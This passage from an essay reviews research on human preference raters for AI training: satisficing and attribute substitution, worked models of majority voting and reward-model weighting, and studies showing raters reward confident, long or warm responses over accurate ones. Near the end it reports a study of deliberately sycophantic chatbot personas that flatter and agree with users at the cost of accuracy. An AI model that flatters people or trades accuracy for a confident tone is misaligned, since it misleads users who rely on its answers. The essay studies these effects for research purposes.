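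Krosnick thinks satisficing explains patterns of acquiescence that the other accounts cannot. People acquiesce more when a question is difficult, when they are tired, and when someone has encouraged them to guess. A fixed personality would not explain why the same person agrees more at the end of an interview than at the start. Krosnick also found no strong link between acquiescence and personality traits, though he is judging rivals to his own theory.

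A harder problem is that people who agree with everything in one set of questions often don't in another. When people answered two sets of agree/disagree questions about different things on the same occasion, their acquiescence on the two sets correlated only .34 on average, so differences on one set account for about 12% of the variation on the other (0.34² ≈ 0.12). For yes/no questions, the correlation was .16. This counts against personality as the main cause, and also against low ability, which does not change between two pages of a questionnaire. Passing inattention fits better, and would also explain why people acquiesce to more similar degrees when two questions are close together in time.

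### Giving everything the same rating

Respondents who rate a long list of items on a single scale can avoid nearly all the work by giving every item the same rating. Survey researchers call this straightlining or nondifferentiation. Krosnick and Alwin looked for it in the question about children's qualities, which about 470 people answered. Nearly 10% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two.

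Each of these people may have meant the ratings they gave. All 13 qualities are desirable, and the question doesn't ask respondents to tell them apart. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that variation in ratings partly reflects real preferences, so they looked at who varied least. Less educated respondents varied their ratings less, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was only .25. The researchers also expected parents to make finer distinctions than people without children, because the topic should matter more to parents, but they found no such difference.

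Removing the people who made few distinctions among the qualities changed the survey's conclusions. Earlier studies that asked people to rank the qualities had found that those who valued conformity in children tended to value self-direction less. In the ratings, this correlation was weak (−.12), but it strengthened to as much as −.47 as Krosnick and Alwin excluded more of the respondents who gave similar ratings throughout.

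This does not prove that the excluded people were satisficing. Rankings force trade-offs, since a quality can move up only if another moves down, and people who rate everything alike report no trade-off. Removing them was therefore likely to make the ratings look more like rankings, whatever their reasons for answering that way. Krosnick and Alwin reported a more persuasive finding later, in 1988. Once they removed such respondents, ratings were as valid as rankings, which otherwise tend to yield better data.

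### Saying "don't know" and choosing at random

Many survey designers offer a "don't know" or "no opinion" option so that people without an opinion need not invent one. Without it, respondents will give opinions on obscure laws and even on things that do not exist. Krosnick suspects that the option also attracts people who do have an opinion but would rather not work out what it is.

The two views make different predictions about the answers that remain. If the no-opinion option removed mainly meaningless answers, the rest should be more reliable, but in the studies Krosnick reviews they were not. Answers to different questions were generally not more strongly related either. When people said they had no opinion and researchers pressed them for one, their answers were valid and helped predict other things about them.

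Changes in motivation provide further evidence of satisficing. People chose "no opinion" more often late in a questionnaire, and less often when researchers gave them an inducement to answer carefully or described the survey's sponsor as prestigious. A prestigious sponsor does not give anyone an opinion they lacked, so some people who chose "no opinion" were probably avoiding work. Others choose it because they are torn, do not understand the question, or think that only experts should answer.

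Two Cold War survey questions show how hard it can be to tell who is satisficing. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations were working for a real peace with Israel. Answers to the two questions were strongly related when the survey had no "no opinion" option. When it offered that option and the people who chose it were excluded, the relationship fell to zero. Perhaps the option removed people who were giving the same answer twice, or perhaps it let people with real opinions avoid giving them. Krosnick and Alwin admit that either response could be satisficing, so the theory fits both results and can't be used to decide which version of the survey to believe.

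The last pattern is choosing at random, which Krosnick expects when a question offers no cue to a safe answer. Hardly anyone has tested this prediction. Only 2 of the 141 articles in the review by Roberts and colleagues measured random answering, probably because a single random answer looks like any other answer.

### Long questionnaires

If fatigue causes satisficing, signs of satisficing should increase as a questionnaire goes on. Straightlining and "no opinion" answers do become more common toward the end, but one study of rating scales found that order effects were no stronger for later questions.

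Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho studied a survey that asks people to rate the tasks involved in a job, which a certification program uses to decide what to test. They randomized the order of the task blocks, so the tasks that came late were not systematically less important. Respondents still gave lower average ratings to later tasks. The effect was stronger among those who never finished the survey for ratings of importance and of whether people needed the skill when certified.

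Position therefore changes answers, at least in this survey. Satisficing is a plausible reason, but it does not predict the direction of the change. Krosnick and Alwin expected people who saved effort to rate children's qualities near the top of the scale, but here the ratings drifted down. A researcher could explain either result afterward by saying that tired people choose whichever answer seems safest. Gigerenzer criticized similar flexibility in Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics.

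### When respondents guess what the question means

Some effects that look like carelessness come from respondents trying to understand what the researcher means. In conversation, people assume that a speaker has a reason for what they say and when they say it. Krosnick describes experiments in which respondents gave more weight to information that came later in a question, because they assumed the earlier part was background and the later part was the main point.

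Tourangeau and Rasinski tested such an inference with the Monetary Control Bill, a little-known proposed law. When a block of questions about inflation came just before it, 27.5% of respondents favored the bill and 55% said they did not know. When neutral questions came before it, 12.5% favored it and 62.5% did not know. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, 8.8% favored it. Respondents apparently assumed the bill was meant to fight inflation because it came right after questions about inflation. When the experiment was repeated with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared if the wording made clear what the issue was.

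These respondents had no settled opinion to report, which can also be true of raters. They may not have saved any effort, since working out a meaning from context takes some thought. A clearer question should help such people more than a better incentive would. The inference account explains the effects of fatigue less well, because people have no obvious reason to read a question differently on page ten than on page one.

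### How much of the theory survives?

The theory predicts more of each pattern when the task is harder or respondents have less ability or motivation. The review by Roberts and colleagues provides a rough score for each pattern by counting the articles that found more of it under these conditions and the articles that found less.

| Pattern | Articles that studied it | Found an effect as predicted | Found the opposite |
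|---|---|---|---|
| Favoring options by their position | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" or "no opinion" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Same rating throughout | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The evidence clearly supports the theory for the first two patterns but is little better than evenly split for the others. These counts leave out null results for each pattern, which journals are also less likely to publish, so the true record is probably weaker. On the other hand, some of these studies were not designed to test satisficing, and they measured the patterns in many different ways.

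The personal importance of a topic has been an especially poor predictor of satisficing, although people who care about a topic should work harder on questions about it. In studies that Krosnick reviews, order effects and acquiescence were no more common among people who considered the topic unimportant, and parents straightlined as much as everyone else. Caring about a topic may not motivate people to answer a questionnaire about it carefully. The theory could then still hold, but motivation would have to come from the task, through accountability or a belief that the answers will be used.

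Most studies also infer satisficing from the answers it is meant to explain. Roberts and colleagues found that few researchers had measured effort directly. When a predicted pattern failed to appear, researchers usually concluded that their respondents had not been satisficing, rather than that the theory was wrong. The usual statistical checks on data quality may not help. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, an experiment with university students and paid online respondents, tested the prediction that careless answers make a questionnaire look better than it is and, as its title states, found that they do. This makes sense because a person who gives every item a 4 is perfectly consistent.

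The research also has not established whether people know they are satisficing. Krosnick wrote in 1991 that respondents "compromise their standards and expend less energy", which sounds like a decision. Roberts and colleagues point out that shortcuts can also arise automatically, as in Kahneman's account of System 1, and that very few of the articles they reviewed considered how much control respondents have. If people can satisfice without realizing it, asking them whether they answered carefully will not distinguish satisficing from attribute substitution.

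## How would the labels differ under each theory?

If people can take shortcuts without realizing it, the evidence has to come mostly from their labels. Many labels provide no evidence, because checking the facts and going by tone often lead to the same choice. The useful comparisons are conflict items, in which the response that is better on the target attribute is worse on the heuristic attribute. For example, one answer may be correct but hesitant and the other wrong but confident. A rater who always goes by tone will get all of these wrong, while a rater who clicks at random will get about half of them right.

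### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. On each comparison, a rater judges the target correctly with probability $t$, follows the heuristic attribute with probability $s$, or picks at random with probability $g$, and the three add up to 1. A random pick is right half the time. The heuristic attribute leads to the right answer unless the comparison is a conflict item. Therefore

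$$\text{accuracy on conflict items} = t + \tfrac{g}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy on other items} = t + s + \tfrac{g}{2}.$$

Imagine two crowds of raters who judge the target equally often, 30% of the time. The tone crowd goes by tone in most other cases ($t = .3$, $s = .6$, $g = .1$). The guessing crowd picks at random in all other cases ($t = .3$, $s = 0$, $g = .7$). If 15 raters vote independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

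$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k} p^k (1-p)^{15-k}.$$

| | Tone crowd | Guessing crowd |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right on a conflict item | 35% | 65% |
| One rater is right on another item | 95% | 65% |
| A majority of 15 is right on a conflict item | 11% | 89% |
| A majority of 15 is right on another item | nearly 100% | 89% |

Adding raters makes the guessing crowd's labels more accurate, but it makes the tone crowd's labels on conflict items less accurate. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* explains a result the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. A majority choosing between two options becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and approaches certainty, provided its members are independent and competent, meaning right more than half the time. The tone crowd is independent, and it is competent on average if conflict items are rare, but it is not competent on the conflict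 items.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, accuracy on conflict items also equals $(1 + t - s)/2$. A large enough majority will get these items right whenever $t$ is greater than $s$, however much guessing there is. Suppose raters judge the target 5% of the time and otherwise guess. Each rater is right 52.5% of the time, but the majority vote of 1,001 such raters would be right about 94% of the time.

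A habit of choosing the response on the left can have the same effect as guessing or create a consistent bias, depending on the interface. If 70% of judgments go to the left response and every rater sees the same layout, a majority vote of 15 raters will be wrong 95% of the time when the better response is on the right. Shuffling the layout for each rater turns the same habit into random error. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for a confident tone, because a response's tone is the same on either side of the screen.

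Real raters are also unlikely to be fully independent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish bias from correlated errors in a hypothesis about raters under prolonged stress. If stress pushes judgments in one direction, averaging does not remove the bias, even when raters are independent. If raters' errors are also correlated, averaging improves precision less. By a standard formula from survey statistics, 15 raters with a correlation of .2 would give about the same precision as four independent raters (15/(1 + 14 × .2) ≈ 3.9), so the guessing crowd would need more people to reach the same accuracy.

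### Agreement as a sign of quality

Developers often have no correct answers to compare labels with. The checks Coyne lists include agreement among annotators and agreement with the designers' own labels. In the model, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. On conflict items this is 54.5% for both crowds, since $p = .35$ and $p = .65$ give the same sum. Agreement among annotators therefore can't distinguish a crowd that is usually right on these items from one that is usually wrong.

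Over a whole dataset, the crowd with higher agreement can produce less accurate majority votes. Suppose one item in five is a conflict item. Two members of the tone crowd then agree 83% of the time, and two members of the guessing crowd agree 54.5% of the time. Individual labels are right 83% of the time in the tone crowd and 65% in the guessing crowd, so a developer who buys one label per item would have a reason to prefer the tone crowd. With a majority vote of 15 labels per item, however, the tone crowd is right on 82% of items and the guessing crowd on 89%. Nearly all of the tone crowd's remaining errors favor the confident response.

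Coyne also asks whether a rater who gives too many unexpected answers should be removed from the pool. Suppose 30% of the tone crowd always check the facts, 60% always go by tone and 10% always guess. The tone raters would agree with the majority on about 98% of items, the fact-checkers on 82% and the guessers on 50%. A developer who dropped everyone below 90% would lose all the fact-checkers, who are the only raters doing the job properly, along with the guessers.

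High agreement still rules out widespread random clicking, but it doesn't show what the raters are agreeing about. A crowd can share a mistaken intuition even with money at stake. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, had football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season against point spreads, which require the favorite to win by more than a set margin. The spreads were unfavorable to the favorites, but fans still bet on the favorites too often, even when they knew about the spreads. This bias grew as the season went on. When fans estimated the difference in score instead, the crowd's predictions were unbiased.

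This looks like substitution, because fans seem to have answered which team will win instead of whether it will win by enough. The result also bears on whether enough practice corrects a shared bias. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced intuitive choices.

### What the reward model would learn

Most developers do not collect 15 labels per item, but a reward model does some averaging of its own by fitting one set of scores to thousands of comparisons. Consider a very simple reward model that knows only which response is more accurate and which sounds more confident. It gives accuracy a weight $a$ and tone a weight $b$. With enough labels from the tone crowd, the Bradley-Terry formula requires

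$$a + b = \ln\frac{.95}{.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad a - b = \ln\frac{.35}{.65} \approx -0.62,$$

which gives $a \approx 1.2$ and $b \approx 1.8$. Tone counts for about one and a half times as much as accuracy. Labels from the guessing crowd would give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and tone a weight of zero, so the reward model would be less sure of itself but would favor the right response.

Random errors have more complicated effects on real reward models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on a public set of comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The correlation between score and length rose from .16 with the original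 labels to .39 when half the labels were flipped, which left them with no information. Guessing can therefore lead a reward model to favor long answers even when no rater expressed that preference.

It also matters which pairs are mislabeled. Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest score gaps left it largely intact. Selecting pairs by score gap is not the same as having raters follow a shared cue, but both concentrate errors on particular items.

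### The predictions

The guessing crowd represents only strong satisficers who pick at random. Weak satisficers still judge to some extent, so the theory makes different predictions for them.

| Observation | Attribute substitution | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on conflict items | Favor the heuristic attribute | Favor whichever cue the rater noticed | Random, or favor a position |
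| Agreement among raters | High where raters share the heuristic attribute | High where raters share a cue | Close to chance if the layout is shuffled |
| Same item shown again | Usually the same label | Changes if the rater's effort changes | Often changes |
| Later in a session | Little change, or sudden insight | More errors as the rater tires | More errors as the rater tires |
| Harder target | More errors on conflict items | More errors | More errors |
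| Higher pay | Little effect unless the rater thinks to check | Fewer errors, if the rater is able | Fewer errors, if the rater is able |
| Greater ability | Fewer errors if the rater knows the subject | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| Awareness | Believes they judged the target | May know they were hasty | Probably knows they did not judge |
| Attention checks | Passes | Usually passes | Often fails |

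An experiment on the bat-and-ball puzzle illustrates several of the predictions for substitution. In a session of about an hour, Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the puzzle, mixed with 50 versions in which the tempting answer was correct. Participants weren't told whether they were right. Even after time to reflect, 38 of the 62 gave mostly wrong answers from beginning to end. On the last puzzle, 98% of wrong final answers were the tempting one, although two other wrong options were available.

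Participants' final answers to the versions without a trap were 99% correct, so they were reading and would have passed an ordinary attention check. If passing a check takes eight correct answers out of ten, then in the illustrative model a member of the tone crowd passes 99% of the time when tone and accuracy agree on every item, and a member of the guessing crowd passes 26% of the time. When tone and accuracy conflict on every item, the tone crowd's pass rate falls to about 0.5%. Eckman and colleagues suggest that items with known labels could catch raters who satisfice. Such items could also catch substitution, but only if tone and accuracy conflict on some of them.

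Ten other participants answered wrongly at first and then caught on, always before the twentieth puzzle. Fatigue would have made their answers worse over time. Raters may have fewer such insights, since they can't confirm with a simple sum that a response is helpful. Among participants who kept answering wrongly, the extra time spent on puzzles with the trap, compared with the version without it, fell from about 0.7 to 0.4 seconds as the session went on. The times varied enormously, so this is only weak evidence that doubt fades with practice.

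The prediction about repeated items depends on whether each rater sticks to one habit or switches between them, which the model doesn't specify. If 60% of the tone crowd always go by tone, 30% always check the facts and 10% always guess, raters who see a conflict item twice will give it the same label 95% of the time on average. If every rater instead switches unpredictably between the three, the figure is 54.5%, the same as for the guessing crowd if its members also switched unpredictably. The puzzle results favor fixed habits, at least in arithmetic. Inconsistency can also be systematic. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it leaned in a particular direction in two sets of ratings.

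### Pay

Pay may not be the cleanest way to separate the theories. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested very large incentives on 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, more than their typical monthly income. The larger bonus raised the time they spent by about 40%. In five of six tasks, including problems that test base-rate neglect, it made no statistically detectable difference to errors. Error rates across the tasks still ranged from 40% to 90% with the large bonus.

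The exception was a short test of intuitive reasoning that includes the bat-and-ball puzzle, where scores improved by about 0.2 standard deviations. Kahneman uses that puzzle as an example of lax monitoring, so the result complicates the prediction that higher pay does little to reduce substitution. Extra effort should help when people can easily check their first answer and the money leads them to do so. Raters who judge accuracy by tone might likewise do better if higher pay leads them to look up a claim, but not if they spend the extra time rereading the confident response.

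If higher pay doesn't change the labels, that doesn't prove substitution either. Enke and colleagues think that some problems are too hard for people who lack the right way of looking at them. A rater who cannot follow a medical argument may knowingly judge it by its tone, and a bonus won't change that.

### Where the theories overlap

In the model, $s$ describes how labels relate to a cue, but not why a rater used it. Weak satisficing, as Krosnick defines it, can involve biased recall, so it can also produce errors in the same direction. Suppose two raters compare a long, confident answer with a short, hesitant one. One feels that the confident answer is more accurate, without noticing that they judged its tone. The other intends to check three claims, gets bored after the first and settles for the answer that sounds more knowledgeable. Both choose the confident answer and may do so on every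 similar item.

The 11% and 89% in the worked example therefore show the difference between raters who share a cue and raters who guess. They correspond to substitution and satisficing only if the satisficers pick at random, because weak satisficers who share a cue belong with the raters who judge by tone.

The table's rows on the direction of errors, agreement among raters and attention checks can therefore distinguish cue-following from guessing, but not whether a rater followed the cue unknowingly or to save effort. The rows on difficulty and ability are even less useful, since both theories predict more shortcuts when the target is hard to judge and fewer when the rater knows the subject well.

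Showing a rater the same item twice can help distinguish the theories if researchers vary the rater's effort between showings. A rater who is satisficing, and judges by tone to save work, may label the item properly when fresh and carelessly two hours later, so the label changes. A rater who is substituting attributes, and sincerely mistakes tone for accuracy, should give the same label both times. A stable label under constant conditions is weaker evidence of substitution, because a rater can be careless in the same way every day.

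In the clearest cases, the two theories can be told apart by whether raters know they took a shortcut. A rater who admits to skipping the second response was not unknowingly substituting one attribute for another. A sincere claim to have judged accuracy is harder to interpret, because people can explain choices they never made. Wu asked 50 participants to justify their preferences between pairs of AI responses and, on four trials each, secretly showed them the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by the planet Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. Careless readers would miss such swaps too, so the result fits both theories. It is mainly evidence that raters' written reasons are an unreliable guide to how they chose.

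Where the effect of pay alone is ambiguous, adding a reminder could help distinguish the theories. Researchers could give some raters a bonus for accuracy, others a note that confident answers are often wrong, others both, and the rest neither. Substitution predicts that the note will help even without the bonus, because it reminds raters that a confident answer may not be correct, and that the bonus will help less without the note. Satisficing predicts that the bonus will help by itself, while the note will do little for raters who don't want to check.

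The note may still fail for other reasons. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers asked people to consider whether the ball in a $110 version of the puzzle might cost $5. Most still answered $10. When the researchers put the answer in the instructions and told people to enter it, 23% still got it wrong. The researchers distinguish the "careless", who correct themselves once told they are wrong, from the "hopeless", who are unable or unwilling to work out the answer. But people who failed to enter the answer they were given may not have read it. A rater who ignores the note could also be satisficing, so researchers would need to check that raters had read it.

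## Do raters judge an easier attribute than the one they are asked about?

Raters probably mistake a confident tone for factual accuracy. The best evidence comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which had separate groups of people judge the same chatbot responses for quality, errors and assertiveness. The evidence on length, formatting and warmth is weaker, partly because many studies only ask raters which response they prefer, and preferring long answers isn't a mistake.

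### Confident answers and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues asked models to summarize a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. They varied the style of the responses with hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. This produced 1,500 responses.

One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5. Another marked whether each response contained any of seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. Nobody could do more than one task, which makes the study resemble Kahneman and Frederick's heuristic elicitation design. The researchers also checked 300 responses for errors themselves.

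| Style of response | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked factual errors three times as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones, while the researchers found twice as many in the assertive ones. If the 300 checked responses were typical, the crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious responses (7.1/12.5) and 9% of those in assertive ones (2.2/24.6). They also noticed fewer misrepresentations of the request in assertive responses. Complex language didn't mislead them this way. They marked about as many factual errors in complex responses as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

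As in the Tom W. experiment, people's judgments followed the easy attribute when the evidence favored the opposite answer. But this study's results are less certain. The researchers checked 300 responses across five styles, or about 60 per style, and fewer after they excluded refusals. The 24.6% and 12.5% therefore represent roughly 14 and 6 faulty responses, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

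The finding would hold even if assertive responses were no less accurate than cautious ones. The crowd would be right only if cautious responses contained three times as many factual errors as assertive ones, which would mean the researchers' labels were badly wrong.

It is harder to say why the crowd judged by tone. Their instructions were to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the request, sometimes with a whole news article, read two responses and answer seven questions about each. Many can't have looked up much. Some may have sincerely felt that the assertive responses were accurate, which would fit attribute substitution, and others may have known that they hadn't checked, which would fit weak satisficing.

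Some raters may have done better than the table suggests. The researchers generally collected four ratings per response and took the most common answer, so a single careful fact-checker would have been outvoted.

### Why the correlation with quality proves less

Ratings of assertiveness correlated .68 with ratings of overall quality, and ratings of complexity correlated .53. These correlations resemble those in the Tom W. and Linda experiments but are weaker evidence of substitution. The quality raters were told to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with the response, so a rater who enjoys confident answers and scores them highly has followed the instructions.

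The assertiveness ratings also covered more than tone, because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a response can be persuasive because it is good. The instruction to sound uncertain also made some responses less useful. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious response claimed to know little about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. Raters had good reason to mark that down regardless of its tone. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises perceived quality or the reverse.

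An earlier experiment in the same study, with 900 responses, measured how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The quality raters may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and given them little weight. Only the first explanation would suggest that they judged an easier attribute in place of accuracy, and even then, they had not been asked to judge accuracy.

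### One flaw makes the rest look worse

The earlier experiment also included attention checks, which the researchers called distractors. Each check paired a response to the request with one that a model had written for a different request. Raters gave the mismatched response the lower score over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the responses rather than clicking at random. However, a rater who judged by tone would also pass this check.

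Raters correctly marked the misplaced responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither of the last two judgments makes sense, because a correct recipe is still correct under an unrelated question. The instructions had explicitly said that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factual accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form a general impression, perhaps unconsciously, and that it then affects their answers to the specific questions. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It would be a form of attribute substitution if raters answered "is this factually wrong?" based on a feeling that the response was bad. Kahneman thought such feelings could stand in for almost any attribute.

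Other explanations are possible. Some raters may have thought that a summary of the wrong article was a false summary, despite the instructions. Others may have seen that a response was useless and lost interest in judging it fairly. But they didn't just tick every box, since they marked no more repetition, refusals or formatting errors than usual. Those problems are easy to see, while the judgments that the impression affected take more work.

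This is better evidence of a halo effect than a correlation between ratings would be. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) explains that in essay scoring, raw scores for different qualities rise together largely because some writers are better at all of them. That explanation doesn't apply here, because moving a response to the wrong request doesn't change its facts.

Two more recent studies found similar blurring between attributes. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Raising its competence from minimal to medium increased warmth ratings by 1.1 points, while raising its warmth by the same step increased them by 1.8 points. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics evaluate answers from four chatbots. The academics often confused correctness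 with relevance, consistency and use of sources, and they relied more on surface features in later rounds. The study only illustrates the problem, because it had three evaluators and its tasks and forms changed between rounds.

### A stricter test

To test substitution strictly, researchers would name the target attribute and the suspected heuristic attribute in advance, then include pairs in which the two favor different responses. For accuracy and tone, they could write each answer in four versions of the same length and format: correct and confident, correct and hesitant, wrong and confident, and wrong and hesitant. One group of raters would choose the more accurate response in each pair, and another group the more confident one. Outside experts who didn't know the hypothesis would check the claims from a plain list, so that tone couldn't influence them.

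The groups have to be separate because one question affects the next. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores matched the errors more closely when the same raters had just been looking for errors.

Researchers could then measure how much raters rely on tone. In the earlier illustrative model, raters judge the target with probability $t$, follow the heuristic attribute with probability $s$, and otherwise guess. If $a$ is their accuracy when the correct answer is also the confident one, and $c$ is their accuracy on conflict items, then

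$$s = a - c, \qquad t = a + c - 1.$$

The tone crowd in that model scored 95% and 35%, which gives $s = .6$ and $t = .3$.

Pairs with matching tones would help test whether the tone crowd makes errors on conflict items because its members can't judge accuracy. If the crowd guessed whenever tone didn't favor either response, it would get 65% of these pairs right. If it got 85% right, many of its members could evidently judge accuracy but stopped doing so when one response sounded more confident.

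A serious objection would still be that people who sound confident often know more, so a rater who can't check a claim may be sensible to go by tone. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, a hidden instruction set the tone, which therefore didn't reflect how likely the model was to be right, but the raters couldn't have known that. Researchers could tell raters that the tone was assigned at random, just as the psychology students were told that Tom W.'s sketch came from tests of dubious validity. If raters still went by tone, their choice would be much harder to defend as sensible.

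Finally, the analysis should cover individual raters as well as averages. Some raters should also get the bonuses and reminders that help distinguish substitution from effort-saving.

Two studies carried out parts of such a test. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI responses in six combinations while keeping accuracy out of the comparison. This design can isolate the effect of tone, but it has no conflict items. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) changed the authorship labels on passages. When a label wrongly credited an AI-written passage to a human, readers judging literary style chose that passage 61.5% of the time. Because the text stayed the same, the label itself affected judgments of style.

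### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Assertive tone has a similar effect. The models used in the experiments are now old.

The most detailed recent figures come from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen trained annotators compared pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, they judged which response was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, less harmful and better overall, with ties allowed, and explained each choice in writing. The researchers calculated how often the annotators favored the longer response, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, so 50% means no overall preference for longer or shorter responses.

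| | More relevant | More truthful | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.6% | 50.1% | 60.9% |
| Hindi | 85.6% | 72.3% | 86.7% |
| Average of seven languages | 65.4% | 57.2% | 67.8% |

In English, the annotators tended to rate longer responses as more relevant and better overall, but no more truthful. If they had used length to judge truth, they should have rated longer responses as more truthful too. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each pair, far longer than the crowdworkers in the 2023 study, and were instructed to check facts when needed.

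The Hindi figures look more like a length bias, but they may have another explanation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest Hindi responses, averaging about 298 words, while two of the other four models averaged around 120. If GPT-4o-mini was also more truthful in Hindi, the annotators were right to choose it. The dataset has no separate record of which response was more truthful, so it can't show whether length or truthfulness drove their choices. Ties made up 72% of all truthfulness judgments. Some of those pairs probably contained no factual errors, but a tie is also an easy answer for someone who hasn't checked.

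Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to a controlled test. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature while trying to leave the rest unchanged. In one example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became a long one about "cardiovascular system functionality". Other versions added lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice was taken as the result.

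Across the five features, people's preference for a response correlated slightly negatively with how much of the feature it had (−.12 on average), so they did not automatically prefer the padded response. This counts against a strong version of the claim that raters use length as a stand-in for quality. In ordinary data, longer responses may win because they contain more content, and raters may stop favoring them when the extra words add nothing.

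But the test was easier than real rating work. Exaggerated padding is easy to notice, and a slightly longer answer that seems more thorough may mislead raters more easily. The raters in the test also gave preferences rather than judging a named target such as accuracy. And a majority vote of three can hide one rater who always chooses the longer response.

### Lists and citations

Lists may be an exception to the general indifference that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from existing training data, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. In the controlled pairs, reward models strongly favored lists, and people's preferences were fairly close to theirs. A list can make an answer easier to use, so choosing one isn't necessarily a shortcut.

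Formatting mattered less in a small check reported in *Judging the Judges* (2026). Two people compared 30 pairs that differed in formatting, such as headers, bullets and bold type. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the result is compatible with no preference.

Readers can count citations at a glance, but checking whether they support a claim takes time. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes by users of chatbots that search the web. Users favored responses with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped a response almost as much as supporting ones. We would expect this if people judged how well supported an answer was by how many sources it listed. However, users voted for the response they preferred, and nobody asked them to judge the sources.

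The pattern also doesn't hold in two other datasets, where *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred responses with fewer but more diverse citations. In one of these datasets, they also penalized responses whose citations didn't match the reference list, so some raters do more than count citations. But that kind of mismatch is visible on the page, while a real source that doesn't support the claim is much harder to catch.

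Raters also pay some attention to correctness. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which explanations people preferred. Raters can notice plausibility without checking whether an explanation is correct, so this result is consistent with both careful judgment and substitution.

### Warmth and flattery

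A friendly chatbot may seem more trustworthy than a blunt one, even if the blunt one is more accurate. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. When simulated users repeatedly challenged the model's answers on a test of truthfulness, the accuracy-first persona was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

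About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one persona or used it for feedback on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. Ratings of respect and satisfaction report personal reactions, so they can't be wrong in the way a judgment of accuracy can. Participants could more plausibly have judged warmth in place of trustworthiness. But the accuracy scores came from a separate test, so participants may never have seen the default persona give a false answer, and may have had no evidence that it deserved less trust.

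The sycophantic personas didn't get higher ratings than the default. If people simply trusted warmer responses more, extra flattery should have raised the ratings. The default already agreed with users often, so more flattery may have made little difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise found that people chose flattering responses only about half the time, although their raters were reading flattery meant for somebody else.

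*The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested chatbot warmth in a search task with right and wrong answers. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more if it was warm, yet only seven mentioned warmth in their open-ended comments. This fits the idea that people use a heuristic attribute without noticing. The evidence is weak because warmth did not significantly affect overall accuracy or how participants checked the answers, and people may not mention a reason they are aware of.

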